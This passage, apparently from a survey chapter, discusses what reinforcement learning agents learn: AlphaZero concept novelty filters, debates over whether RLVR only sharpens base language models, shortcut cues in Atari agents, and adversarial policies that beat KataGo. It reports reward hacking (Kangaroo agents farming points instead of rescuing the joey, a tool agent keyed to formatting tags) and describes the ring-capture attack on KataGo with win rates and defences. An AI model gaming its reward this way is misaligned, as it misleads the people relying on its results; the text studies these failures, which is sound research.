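A concept that passes the first filter may still be familiar to people. The novelty filter uses the matrices from the rank comparison. A technique called singular value decomposition finds the main directions of variation in each and orders them by how much variation they account for. Let h₁, …, h_k be the first k directions for human games and a₁, …, a_k those for AlphaZero's games. The novelty of a concept vector v is

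min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²

Each term is the squared error that remains after reconstructing v as well as possible from one set of directions. The coefficients β and γ come from linear regression. A positive score means that the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better. (The paper's formula takes the directions from the matrix U, but with positions as rows they should come from V, since the columns of U have one number per position and v has one per neuron.)

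For example, suppose a layer has two neurons. Human games vary mainly in the first and AlphaZero's games mainly in the second, and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). With k = 1, the human direction can reproduce the 0.6 and leaves an error of 0.8² = 0.64. AlphaZero's direction can reproduce the 0.8 and leaves an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The novelty score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

Schut and colleagues calculate the score for several values of k and accept a concept only if the error is lower with AlphaZero's directions for all of them. This filter was much less strict than the teachability filter, removing 27.1% of the concepts that had passed it. Together, the two filters would reduce 10,000 candidates to about 175.

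### Whether the score measures what people know

The novelty score uses the activations of AlphaZero's network on grandmaster games as a proxy for H, everything that people know about chess. The score therefore depends on the positions that arose in those games, which are an imperfect guide to what people understood.

The filter could make a known idea look new. A player may understand a plan but never get to carry it out, because the opponent sees it coming and prevents it. The plan might appear in books and post-game analysis, but rarely in actual games. If the copy of itself that AlphaZero played against allowed the plan more often, the filter might classify the plan as original to AlphaZero.

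The score could also make a new idea look known. A human game may reach a position that calls for an AlphaZero plan that neither player notices. The network's activations for that position may still include the concept, and the filter would then count it as part of the human games. The measure therefore isn't consistently biased towards finding or missing novelty.

Another problem is that the comparison is relative, so a concept can pass even when human games reconstruct it almost as well as AlphaZero's do. In an extreme case, an error of 0.05 with the human directions and 0.04 with AlphaZero's would be enough, as long as AlphaZero's error was lower for every k. Schut and colleagues also derive their concept vectors from positions in AlphaZero's games, which could make those vectors easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's directions whatever they represent. This could be checked by deriving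 vectors for familiar concepts from the same games and putting them through the filter. If most of them passed too, passing would be weak evidence of novelty.

Schut and colleagues prefer a numerical score to a judgement in words because any description of a new concept has to use existing words, so it will inevitably resemble existing ideas. They also recognise that the novelty of a chess idea is partly subjective, since almost any complex plan is related to some general principle. But without a description in words, nobody can look up the concept in the chess literature, where much of what people know is written down. The four grandmasters in the teaching experiment provide better evidence that specialists didn't already have these ideas, because they described some of the moves as new or unnatural.

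The filters give fairly good evidence that AlphaZero's games contain patterns that are less common in grandmaster games, but weaker evidence that no person knew the ideas behind those patterns.

### Familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations

In one position that illustrates what might be new, a grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. White takes two moves to reach the same square, but Black's pawn now stands on h6, which leaves the black king more exposed.

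A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight. By the usual count, that is 9 points for 6. Players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but here White goes on developing its pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better in the resulting position with the black pawn on h6 and would be lost without that pawn.

Strong players know how to provoke a weakness and that a queen sacrifice can be correct. According to Schut and colleagues, the grandmaster was surprised to see the two ideas combined. In another example, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

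Schut and colleagues suggest that people have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in a given kind of position, whereas AlphaZero formed its own. It puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. This can be consistent with the conventional piece values that McGrath and colleagues recovered, because those values are averages over many positions. AlphaZero could value a queen conventionally on average and still evaluate the exceptions better than people do.

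On this view, much of AlphaZero's new knowledge is about when familiar concepts apply and how much weight each deserves. Such knowledge can be valuable even when every part is familiar, as with the single number that combined the red and green lights on the monkey's box. Chess players may likewise have all the concepts they need to judge a queen sacrifice but not have worked out how to combine them.

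As with Pravetz's groups of Go positions, a researcher could test how accurately known concepts predict a discovered concept's score, v · z. If a flexible model could predict the score from known concepts on new positions, the discovered concept would be a new combination of old ones.

Schut and colleagues used a graph to link their discovered concepts to human-labelled ones. The concept behind the queen sacrifice is connected with gaining space and with recapturing material. These links are loose, and Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the positions for this concept have in common. Without a rule for when the idea applies, it's hard to tell a single concept from a collection of good plans that happen to satisfy the same inequalities.

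The method also assumes that a concept is a direction in the network's latent space. The success of linear probes on many kinds of network supports this, but some concepts can't be represented this way. For example, if a concept is present when exactly one of two neurons is active, no weighted sum of the two can separate the positions that have it from those that don't. Schut and colleagues accept that they may have missed such concepts. They also look for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan may depend on several. Any missed concepts would not undermine the ones they found, but these assumptions affect which concepts the method finds, so the results are not a complete list of what AlphaZero knows.

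### Later work on chess and Go networks

AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the search on the same network. Much of the later work uses Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same approach.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also contrasts good lines of play with worse ones, but replaces the separate optimisation for each concept with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that learns to express another network's activations as a sum of features from a large dictionary, using only a few at a time. It helps separate features that are hard to identify from individual neurons, because networks often represent more features than they have neurons and a single neuron can respond to several unrelated features. The contrast encourages the autoencoder to learn features that distinguish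 the better line from the worse one. The paper presents the results as new strategic concepts and sorts them into a taxonomy. A feature found without labels may still correspond to an idea that players already have, so it needs the same comparison with the human record as AlphaZero's concepts.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies sparse decomposition to more of Leela's network, including both the attention modules, which pass information between squares, and the layers that process each square separately. Features found this way could help explain how a network arrives at a plan, whereas the vectors for AlphaZero only mark positions where a plan is present.

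For Go, the closest equivalent is Pravetz's grouping of positions, which also starts without human labels but has no filter for novelty.

Other researchers study how Leela's network uses what it represents. Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a separate token, so they can examine what the network stores about each square. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) argues that the network looks ahead to future moves even without its search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continues this work with activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces some activations with those from an altered position and checks whether the network's choice of move changes. Patching is a more direct test of whether the network uses a piece of information than finding a vector that separates good lines from bad ones.

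Information that a network uses in some positions may not determine its move in others. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that Leela's learned preferences about moves can override its look-ahead. A concept found in an agent's activations may therefore point to a better move than the one the agent plays, and someone who watched only its games could miss the concept.

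## Reinforcement learning that starts from human text

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model begins with human writing. Its developers first train a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The resulting base model can sometimes solve mathematics problems even before reinforcement learning begins.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the observation is a question and the agent's action is a whole written response. A program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known one, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The human prior is the base model, with everything it learned from its training text, rather than a short list of concepts that designers tied to particular neurons. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR adds anything to this prior.

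### Counting attempts

Testing each model once per question cannot settle the matter, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries looks much like one that never succeeds. Researchers therefore allow k attempts and count a question as solved if at least one is correct. The chance of this is pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a base model with p = 0.001, the chance of at least one correct answer is 0.1% in one attempt, 23% in 256 attempts and 63% in 1,000. If training raises p to 0.9, the model usually answers correctly on the first try, but checking 1,000 responses from the base model would probably also have turned up a correct one. Training may only have made a rare success reliable, which researchers call sharpening. If the trained model still does better however many attempts the base model gets, that suggests training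 has expanded what the model can solve.

In practice, researchers draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k responses picked from the n would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of ten responses is correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 0.5.

### Base models that catch up

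Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to pairs of models before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six sets of problems. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva set, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Tests of programming and of mathematics with images gave similar curves.

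They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 held-out problems from Omni-MATH and on the 500 problems of MATH500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH, pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 (%) | MATH500, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
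| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, and the loss in pass@256 mostly came later. On MATH500, however, the trained model was a point ahead of the base model after 150 steps. In a comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms, all finished slightly ahead of the base model at pass@256 on MATH500.

Yue and colleagues then compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so they read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model reasoned soundly at least once on five of six such AIME problems, and the trained model on four of six. On two problems, the base model also assigned a high probability to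 the trained model's responses. They conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve.

### Why training reweights the base model

A theoretical argument points the same way. Many versions of RLVR penalise the model for moving away from its base. For a given question, let π₀(y) be the base model's probability of writing the response y, π(y) the trained model's, and R(y) the reward. Training then maximises

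E[R(y)] − β KL(π, π₀)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also measured the distance between student and teacher in the AlphaZero experiments, and β sets the size of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible distribution:

π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimum keeps the base model's distribution and reweights it by reward. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, work out the case where the reward is 0 or 1. If the base model succeeds with probability c, the reweighted model succeeds with probability

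c e^(1/β) / (1 − c + c e^(1/β))

With c = 0.001 and β = 0.11, this is about 0.9. Every correct response becomes about 900 times as likely, so their relative frequencies stay the same. A method of proof that made up 1% of the correct responses before training still makes up 1% afterwards.

Reweighting cannot produce a response whose original probability was zero. But the base model gives every token at least a tiny probability at each step, so it gives some probability to every finite text, including proofs that no one has thought of. The same is true of a program that picks tokens at random, and Yue and colleagues acknowledge that such a program would eventually find a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular 500-token proof about once in 10^2500 attempts. A nonzero probability means a solution is "already in" the base model only in the sense that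 AlphaZero's plans were already in the rules of chess.

In practice, the main limit is the number of attempts. GRPO, the training method in many of these studies, draws a group of responses to each question, often eight, and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If all eight are wrong, none is above average, so the model learns nothing from them under standard GRPO. A run that returns to a question 20 times draws 160 responses. If the model's chance of success stays at one in 1,000, the run has a 15% chance of producing at least one correct response to reinforce. At one in a billion, it has almost no chance, unless practice on other questions makes success more likely.

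An evaluation can also miss rare successes because it draws a limited number of samples. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 failures in a row, a model's chance of success could still be as high as one in 2,700, at 95% confidence. Evaluators usually exclude the least likely tokens at each step, so some responses the model could write never appear in the test.

The reweighting formula makes every correct response at least as likely as before, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, pass@k cannot fall for any k. Since trained models do fail on some problems that their base models could solve, actual training must depart from the formula. Training uses small samples, and because all questions share the same weights, an update for one question can harm performance on another. Some runs also omit the penalty, and then the objective doesn't refer to the base model, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement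 Learning* (2026) notes. When Yue and colleagues added a small penalty, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@128 fell considerably.

### Longer training and the retests

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and periodically reset the penalty to measure distance from the current model instead of the original. In the ideal formula, each reset multiplies the probabilities by another e^(R/β), which has the same effect as a weaker penalty.

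Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, tested the released models on mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and puzzles, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some puzzles. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model solved.

On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL was right at the first attempt 96% of the time, against 12% for the base model. Both solved every question within 2,048 attempts, so training sharpened an ability the base model already had. On three other puzzles, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. On a task that involved counting legs, it scored 28% to the base model's 4% with one attempt, but 30% to the base model's 40% with 1,024. The effect therefore varies by task, with gains and losses that the total doesn't show.

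Some of these changes could be chance, because a model may solve a hard question in one batch of samples and miss it in the next. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) tested whether the reported reversals are statistically sound. For each pair of models, Yang required good evidence both that the trained model was ahead at some small k and that it was behind at a larger one. Under the usual limits on response length, only one of nine publicly available trained models met this standard, and only narrowly. Yue and colleagues had studied four of the nine. All four fell behind their base models in the sample, but three failed the test.

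Those results are partly due to low statistical power. Yang estimates that a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each would detect a loss like ProRL's only about a fifth of the time. The length limit also distorts the comparison. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of one base model's responses and 12% of its trained version's. On the same 1,000 problems, the trained model never fell behind the base model at this limit, but it did at 32,000 tokens.

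Yang therefore assembled 1,060 new competition problems and allowed about 32,000 tokens per response. ProRL scored 11.4 points above its base model with one attempt per problem but 2.1 points below it with 128. Another 1.5-billion-parameter model showed a similar reversal, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss. Yang also trained a small model with four variants of GRPO and tested the results on 3,000 problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096.

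The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, it solved one problem 105 times and never solved the other. The reweighting formula predicts nearly the same improvement for both, because the new success rate depends only on the old one and β. Yang attributes the losses at large k to the 2% to 3% of previously solved problems on which the trained model settles on a single wrong answer. On average, training improved performance on hard problems.

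Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model may have learned something new even if its pass@256 falls. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost 100%. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model's responses less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 over two sets of problems rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

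Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Unlike standard GRPO, their method can learn from these failures by making the sampled wrong responses less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult problem sets. A refined version matched or beat the base model on all four sets they tested, but the gain was less than half a percentage point on three of them. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it scored 63.3% against the base model's 53.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30.

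They also found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR. A model that solves a problem in one of every 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256. Some problems would therefore appear to become solvable even without training, and Chen and colleagues separately analyze this sampling noise.

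Other results from 2026 are mixed:

- *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard GRPO newly solved 5.4% of problems and lost 6.3%.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence for sharpening decisive, but the drop in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 is what one lost problem in a set of 30 would produce.
- Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also argue for sharpening, although pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9% in their experiment. The base model's high starting figure supports their view, but the increase does not.

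### Where training adds more

Reinforcement learning seems to expand the range of problems a model can solve most when the base model was trained on little relevant material. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the training data at each stage. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if earlier training had not covered the task heavily and the reinforcement learning problems were just beyond what the model could already do. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model had first been trained on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning raised only pass@1.

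The clearest recent example of expansion comes from *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal specifications of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems, compared with 85.7% for its starting model. It solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 to 10.6 percentage points between 128 and 256 attempts, so more attempts might have narrowed it further.

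Evidence from comparisons with fewer attempts is weaker. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16, and treats this as evidence of new ability. But a model that can solve a problem 2% of the time will still fail all 16 attempts in 72% of cases. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model with up to 128 attempts. Yang found a similar lasting lead in a small model trained with the same recipe, but its base model had failed to finish 78% of its responses within the length limit, so much of that lead could have come from learning to finish an answer.

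Whether a result counts as sharpening can also depend on how finely one divides a task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes new solutions possible by improving their individual steps. Suppose a problem has 30 independent steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem 21% of the time. The base model could already produce each step easily, but it would not have produced the full solution in any practical number of attempts.

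This depends on whether the model can join the steps. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model solved chains of small algebra problems in which each answer fed into the next. With reinforcement learning, it progressed to longer chains if it had already been trained on two-part chains, but it did not improve if it had been trained only on the individual problems. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

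### Beyond the base model or beyond people

None of these experiments shows that a model has gone beyond human knowledge. They score its responses against answers or tests prepared in advance, so every solution they count is to a problem people could already solve or check. The base model also lacks much of what people know, so a trained model could go well beyond it just by learning known facts. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers, one of Wu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter baseline models found the right answer to only 38.6% of the questions within 2,048 attempts.

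Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, is another example. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still solved more problems than its base model as the number of attempts allowed per problem (k) increased. They concluded that the distilled model had acquired new reasoning patterns, but those patterns came from DeepSeek-R1.

A trained model could also go beyond human knowledge while producing only what its base model could already produce. Human writing does not state everything that follows from it, so a base model might occasionally write a correct proof that no person has found. If it did so once in 1,000 attempts, training it to do so reliably would be sharpening, but the proof would still be new. To recognise such a case, researchers need an unsolved problem and a way to check the answer, as they had for some of the mathematical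 results language models have produced.

Sharpening can therefore be valuable even if it adds no solutions that the base model couldn't already produce. A correct response that appears once in 1,000 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell it from the 999 wrong ones. If training makes it the usual response, it becomes usable in Xu and colleagues' sense, because someone who samples only one response can benefit from it.

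## Learned information that helps the score but misleads

Under the measures discussed so far, from the value of a free neuron to pass@k, information counts as useful if it raises a score. That score usually comes from the agent's training environment, where a cue can work for reasons that make it misleading to anyone else. The Atari game Pong provides a simple example.

### Following the wrong paddle

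In Pong, two players move paddles up and down on opposite sides of the screen to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents for Pong and eight other Atari games whose decisions people can read step by step. They call them Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots. Each agent turns the screen into an action in stages:

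screen → objects → relations → action

The object layer lists each object on the screen and its properties, such as type, colour, size and position. In the experiments, a tool called OCAtari produced this list by reading the game's memory, so it had almost no errors. The relation layer uses functions that people wrote in advance to calculate, for example, the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of simple comparisons. They left out the free channel that Zabounidis and colleagues used, because they wanted people to understand every input to the tree.

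SCoBots did about as well as ordinary deep agents, or slightly better, on all nine games. Most of their decisions in Skiing looked sensible. In one position, for example, the agent steered right because the signed distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. The decision tree for Pong was stranger, because it chose moves by comparing the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

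This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between the heights of the paddle and the ball. A linear regression on the paddle's height would therefore explain at least 98% of the variance in the ball's height (0.99² ≈ 0.98). The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable guide. In ordinary games, the two heights contain nearly the same information, so measuring completeness or usable information would not show which one a player ought to follow.

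To separate them, the researchers tested the trained agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent was invisible but still playing. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents dropped to the level of random play. Scores also fell when the opponent was visible but stopped moving after returning the ball. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a screen that affect a network's choice, had not revealed the problem, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as expected for an agent that played properly.

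Removing the opponent from the list of objects fixed the problem. SCoBots trained without it could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent, so they didn't need information about the opponent to play well. But this fix depends on someone recognising that the cue is misleading. If people remove every feature that looks irrelevant to them, they may also remove useful information that the agent has discovered.

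The paddle cue could arguably be called a discovery. Delfosse and colleagues describe the opponent's behaviour as previously unknown, although whoever programmed the game must have known about it. A player who lost sight of the flickering ball could use the cue. But it would be wrong to conclude that copying the opponent's height is the way to play Pong, because this fails against any opponent that moves differently.

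In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents learned to stay there and punch. They had correctly learned how to score, but their strategy would mislead anyone trying to rescue the joey. When researchers added a reward based on the distance to the joey, their agents completed the level.

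### Easier games and lower scores

The problem seen in Pong also occurs in other games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) modified many Atari games, mostly to make them easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one modified version stops all the cars. They made games easier because a lower score on a harder game might only reflect the added difficulty. If an agent does worse on an easier version, it probably wasn't relying on the skill that the game seems to require.

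About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a modified version. Their scores were higher on the modified version in 13 games and lower in two. The deep agents' scores mostly fell sharply, and even IMPALA, the most robust of them, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. SCoBots lost less than 30% on nine games, but they and other agents that received lists of objects still did badly on most changes to the gameplay.

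These results are good evidence that the agents' skills were narrow, but weaker evidence that each agent relied on a shortcut. A network that has never seen stationary traffic may produce meaningless values when shown it, without relying on any particular misleading cue. In Pong, the decision tree had revealed the cue before the test, but the drop in Freeway has no comparable explanation.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly and train agents much faster. Agents trained on 15 of the unmodified games again tended to do worse on modified versions and rarely did better. They also found the same shortcuts as agents trained on the original games, including in Kangaroo, so the shortcuts are evidently easy to learn from the games themselves and don't depend on a quirk of the old software.

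Some agents learn a model of the game and practise inside it. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) tested five such models separately from the agents that had learned them. It found that strong players could have weak models, and that this gap was widespread across 26 Atari games. A high score is therefore a poor reason to trust what an agent has learned about how its environment works.

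A similar problem occurs in agents that answer questions with the help of tools. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent trained on factual questions, which it usually answered by searching the web, and mathematics questions, which required running code. A particular pair of formatting tags accompanied the factual questions. When the researchers added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web. The paper measures reliance on such a cue by the gap between the error rate in the worst group of cases and the average error rate:

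Δ = R_max − R_avg

Suppose the cue points to the right tool for 95% of questions. An agent that follows only the cue has an average error rate of 5%, so it would look reliable if judged by the average alone. But its error rate is 100% on the mathematics questions that carry the tags, 95 percentage points above the average.

### A weakness in superhuman Go programs

An agent can also lack information that people find easy. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network to predict its replies, but couldn't inspect the network's weights. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

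In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then captured the ring. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. It lost most of its games even with far more search than it needed to beat the best human players:

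| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped, but searching 10 million positions can take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attacker was not a better Go player than KataGo, since it lost to human amateurs, who could handle the rings.

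One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. Other people have since used the strategy against several more Go programs. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

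So a reinforcement learning agent found a strategy that people apparently hadn't known and could then learn. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the strategy. But like the paddle cue in Pong, it is mainly knowledge about a particular kind of opponent, and it wouldn't help much against an amateur who sees the capture coming.

KataGo's network seems to register some difference when a ring is present but to evaluate the ring's safety wrongly. When Wang and colleagues compared a position containing a ring with one that differed by a single stone and had no ring, a few channels in layer 26 of the network responded very differently. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) may therefore go too far in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* when they write that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. Either way, a player who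 used KataGo to study such positions would come to believe that a doomed group was safe.

### The defences so far

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but further training restored much of its success. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two alternatives. In one, an attacker and KataGo took turns adapting to each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. New versions of the ring attack beat them all:

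| Defended program | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The attackers differed in design and training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. Another attacker beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 positions per move. It won by getting KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason, not by using a ring.

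The defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round version when that program searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. People could still carry out some of the attacks, though the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, says the technique is difficult for people to learn when the program searches more. The published tests seem to end with the May 2024 network, so later versions may be more robust.

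### Predictive features that may be artefacts

Features that people can't see, such as whatever an uninterpreted free neuron responds to, are harder to judge than visible ones like the opponent's paddle in Pong or a ring of stones on a Go board. An unseen feature might be a real pattern that people have missed, or noise.

Experiments on image classifiers show that features invisible to people can be predictive. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to images so that a network gave them labels that looked wrong to people. They then trained a second network only on the altered images with those labels, and it still classified ordinary photographs well. The hidden features must have carried information about what the photographs showed. A critic replied that this information had leaked from the first network, which had learned from correct labels. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but argued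 that only the hidden features could have carried the leaked information.

A third possibility, from the philosophy of science, is that such a feature may be an artefact, a regular pattern produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, engineers can approximate a signal that jumps suddenly by adding smooth waves together. The sum overshoots the signal beside the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot isn't part of the signal, but it does mark where the jump is. It could therefore help someone measure the rhythm of a heartbeat, but it could mislead someone who needed the exact voltage to set a pacemaker.

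The Breakout network could have used an artefact in this way. Shrinking the screen to 80 by 80 pixels might make the ball look brighter or dimmer depending on how it lined up with the new pixels, and a free neuron could use that brightness to locate the ball more precisely. This would raise the score, but a person couldn't use the brightness cue on the original screen, and a different image size could make it useless.

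However, a feature isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Many animals have four types of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in birds' feathers that are invisible to most people. To decide how far to trust a hidden feature, researchers need to find out where it comes from. One way is to check whether very different learning methods find it in the same data. But methods that share the cause of an artefact will all produce it, and researchers may not know in advance which settings to vary.

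### Testing a feature outside training

Changing the environment can separate cues that always occurred together in training, as hiding the opponent did in Pong. But the experimenter has to suspect which cue the agent relies on, and an agent that passes the test may still depend on another cue that the change didn't affect. Training an attacker automates part of the search for weaknesses, but can still miss some. During the nine rounds of KataGo training, three attackers did poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, but the final attacker beat those versions too.

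A valid discovery can also fail this kind of test. If an agent found a useful pattern in the timing of Freeway's traffic, stopping the cars would destroy the pattern, and the agent's score might fall while people's scores rose. The result would look like evidence of a shortcut even though the pattern was real in the original game. Using human scores to decide which changes are fair favours the information that people already use.

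Intervening on a feature is more precise. In Pong, an experimenter could redraw the opponent's paddle at a different height in the image the agent sees and leave the ball alone. If the agent's move changed, the agent was using the paddle. Moving the paddle in the game itself, while the ball was travelling towards the agent, would instead test whether the paddle's height causes the ball's. It doesn't, because the ball would keep to its path.

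Even a method designed to find causes can get them wrong when it relies only on observation. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) fitted equations to the contents of Pong's memory while a person played. Because the opponent's paddle usually moves with the ball, their method used the ball's vertical speed as the paddle's. The true rule compares the positions of the ball and the paddle, but the method selected the simpler equation. The researchers propose changing the ball's speed directly to see whether the rule for the paddle changes with it.

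Interventions have limits too. Unnatural values and duplicated features can mislead the experimenter, as they can when a free channel is removed. It may also be impossible to change one feature inside a network without changing others. Finally, information can be useful without being a cause. A falling barometer doesn't cause a storm, but it helps a sailor predict one.

Testing learned information by teaching it to another agent, as the teachability filter for AlphaZero's concepts does, can miss errors that teacher and student share. Deep agents and SCoBots both learned the paddle cue, so teaching it to a beginner would raise the beginner's score in ordinary Pong. A failed transfer is also inconclusive, as a failed lesson is.

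A student with a different architecture may still share the same weakness. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost 2.5% of its games against the original attacker, which had never trained against it and which amateurs can beat. The transformer had learned only through self-play, which may be the source of the shared weakness. A better test would use a student that had learned Go in another way, as people do.

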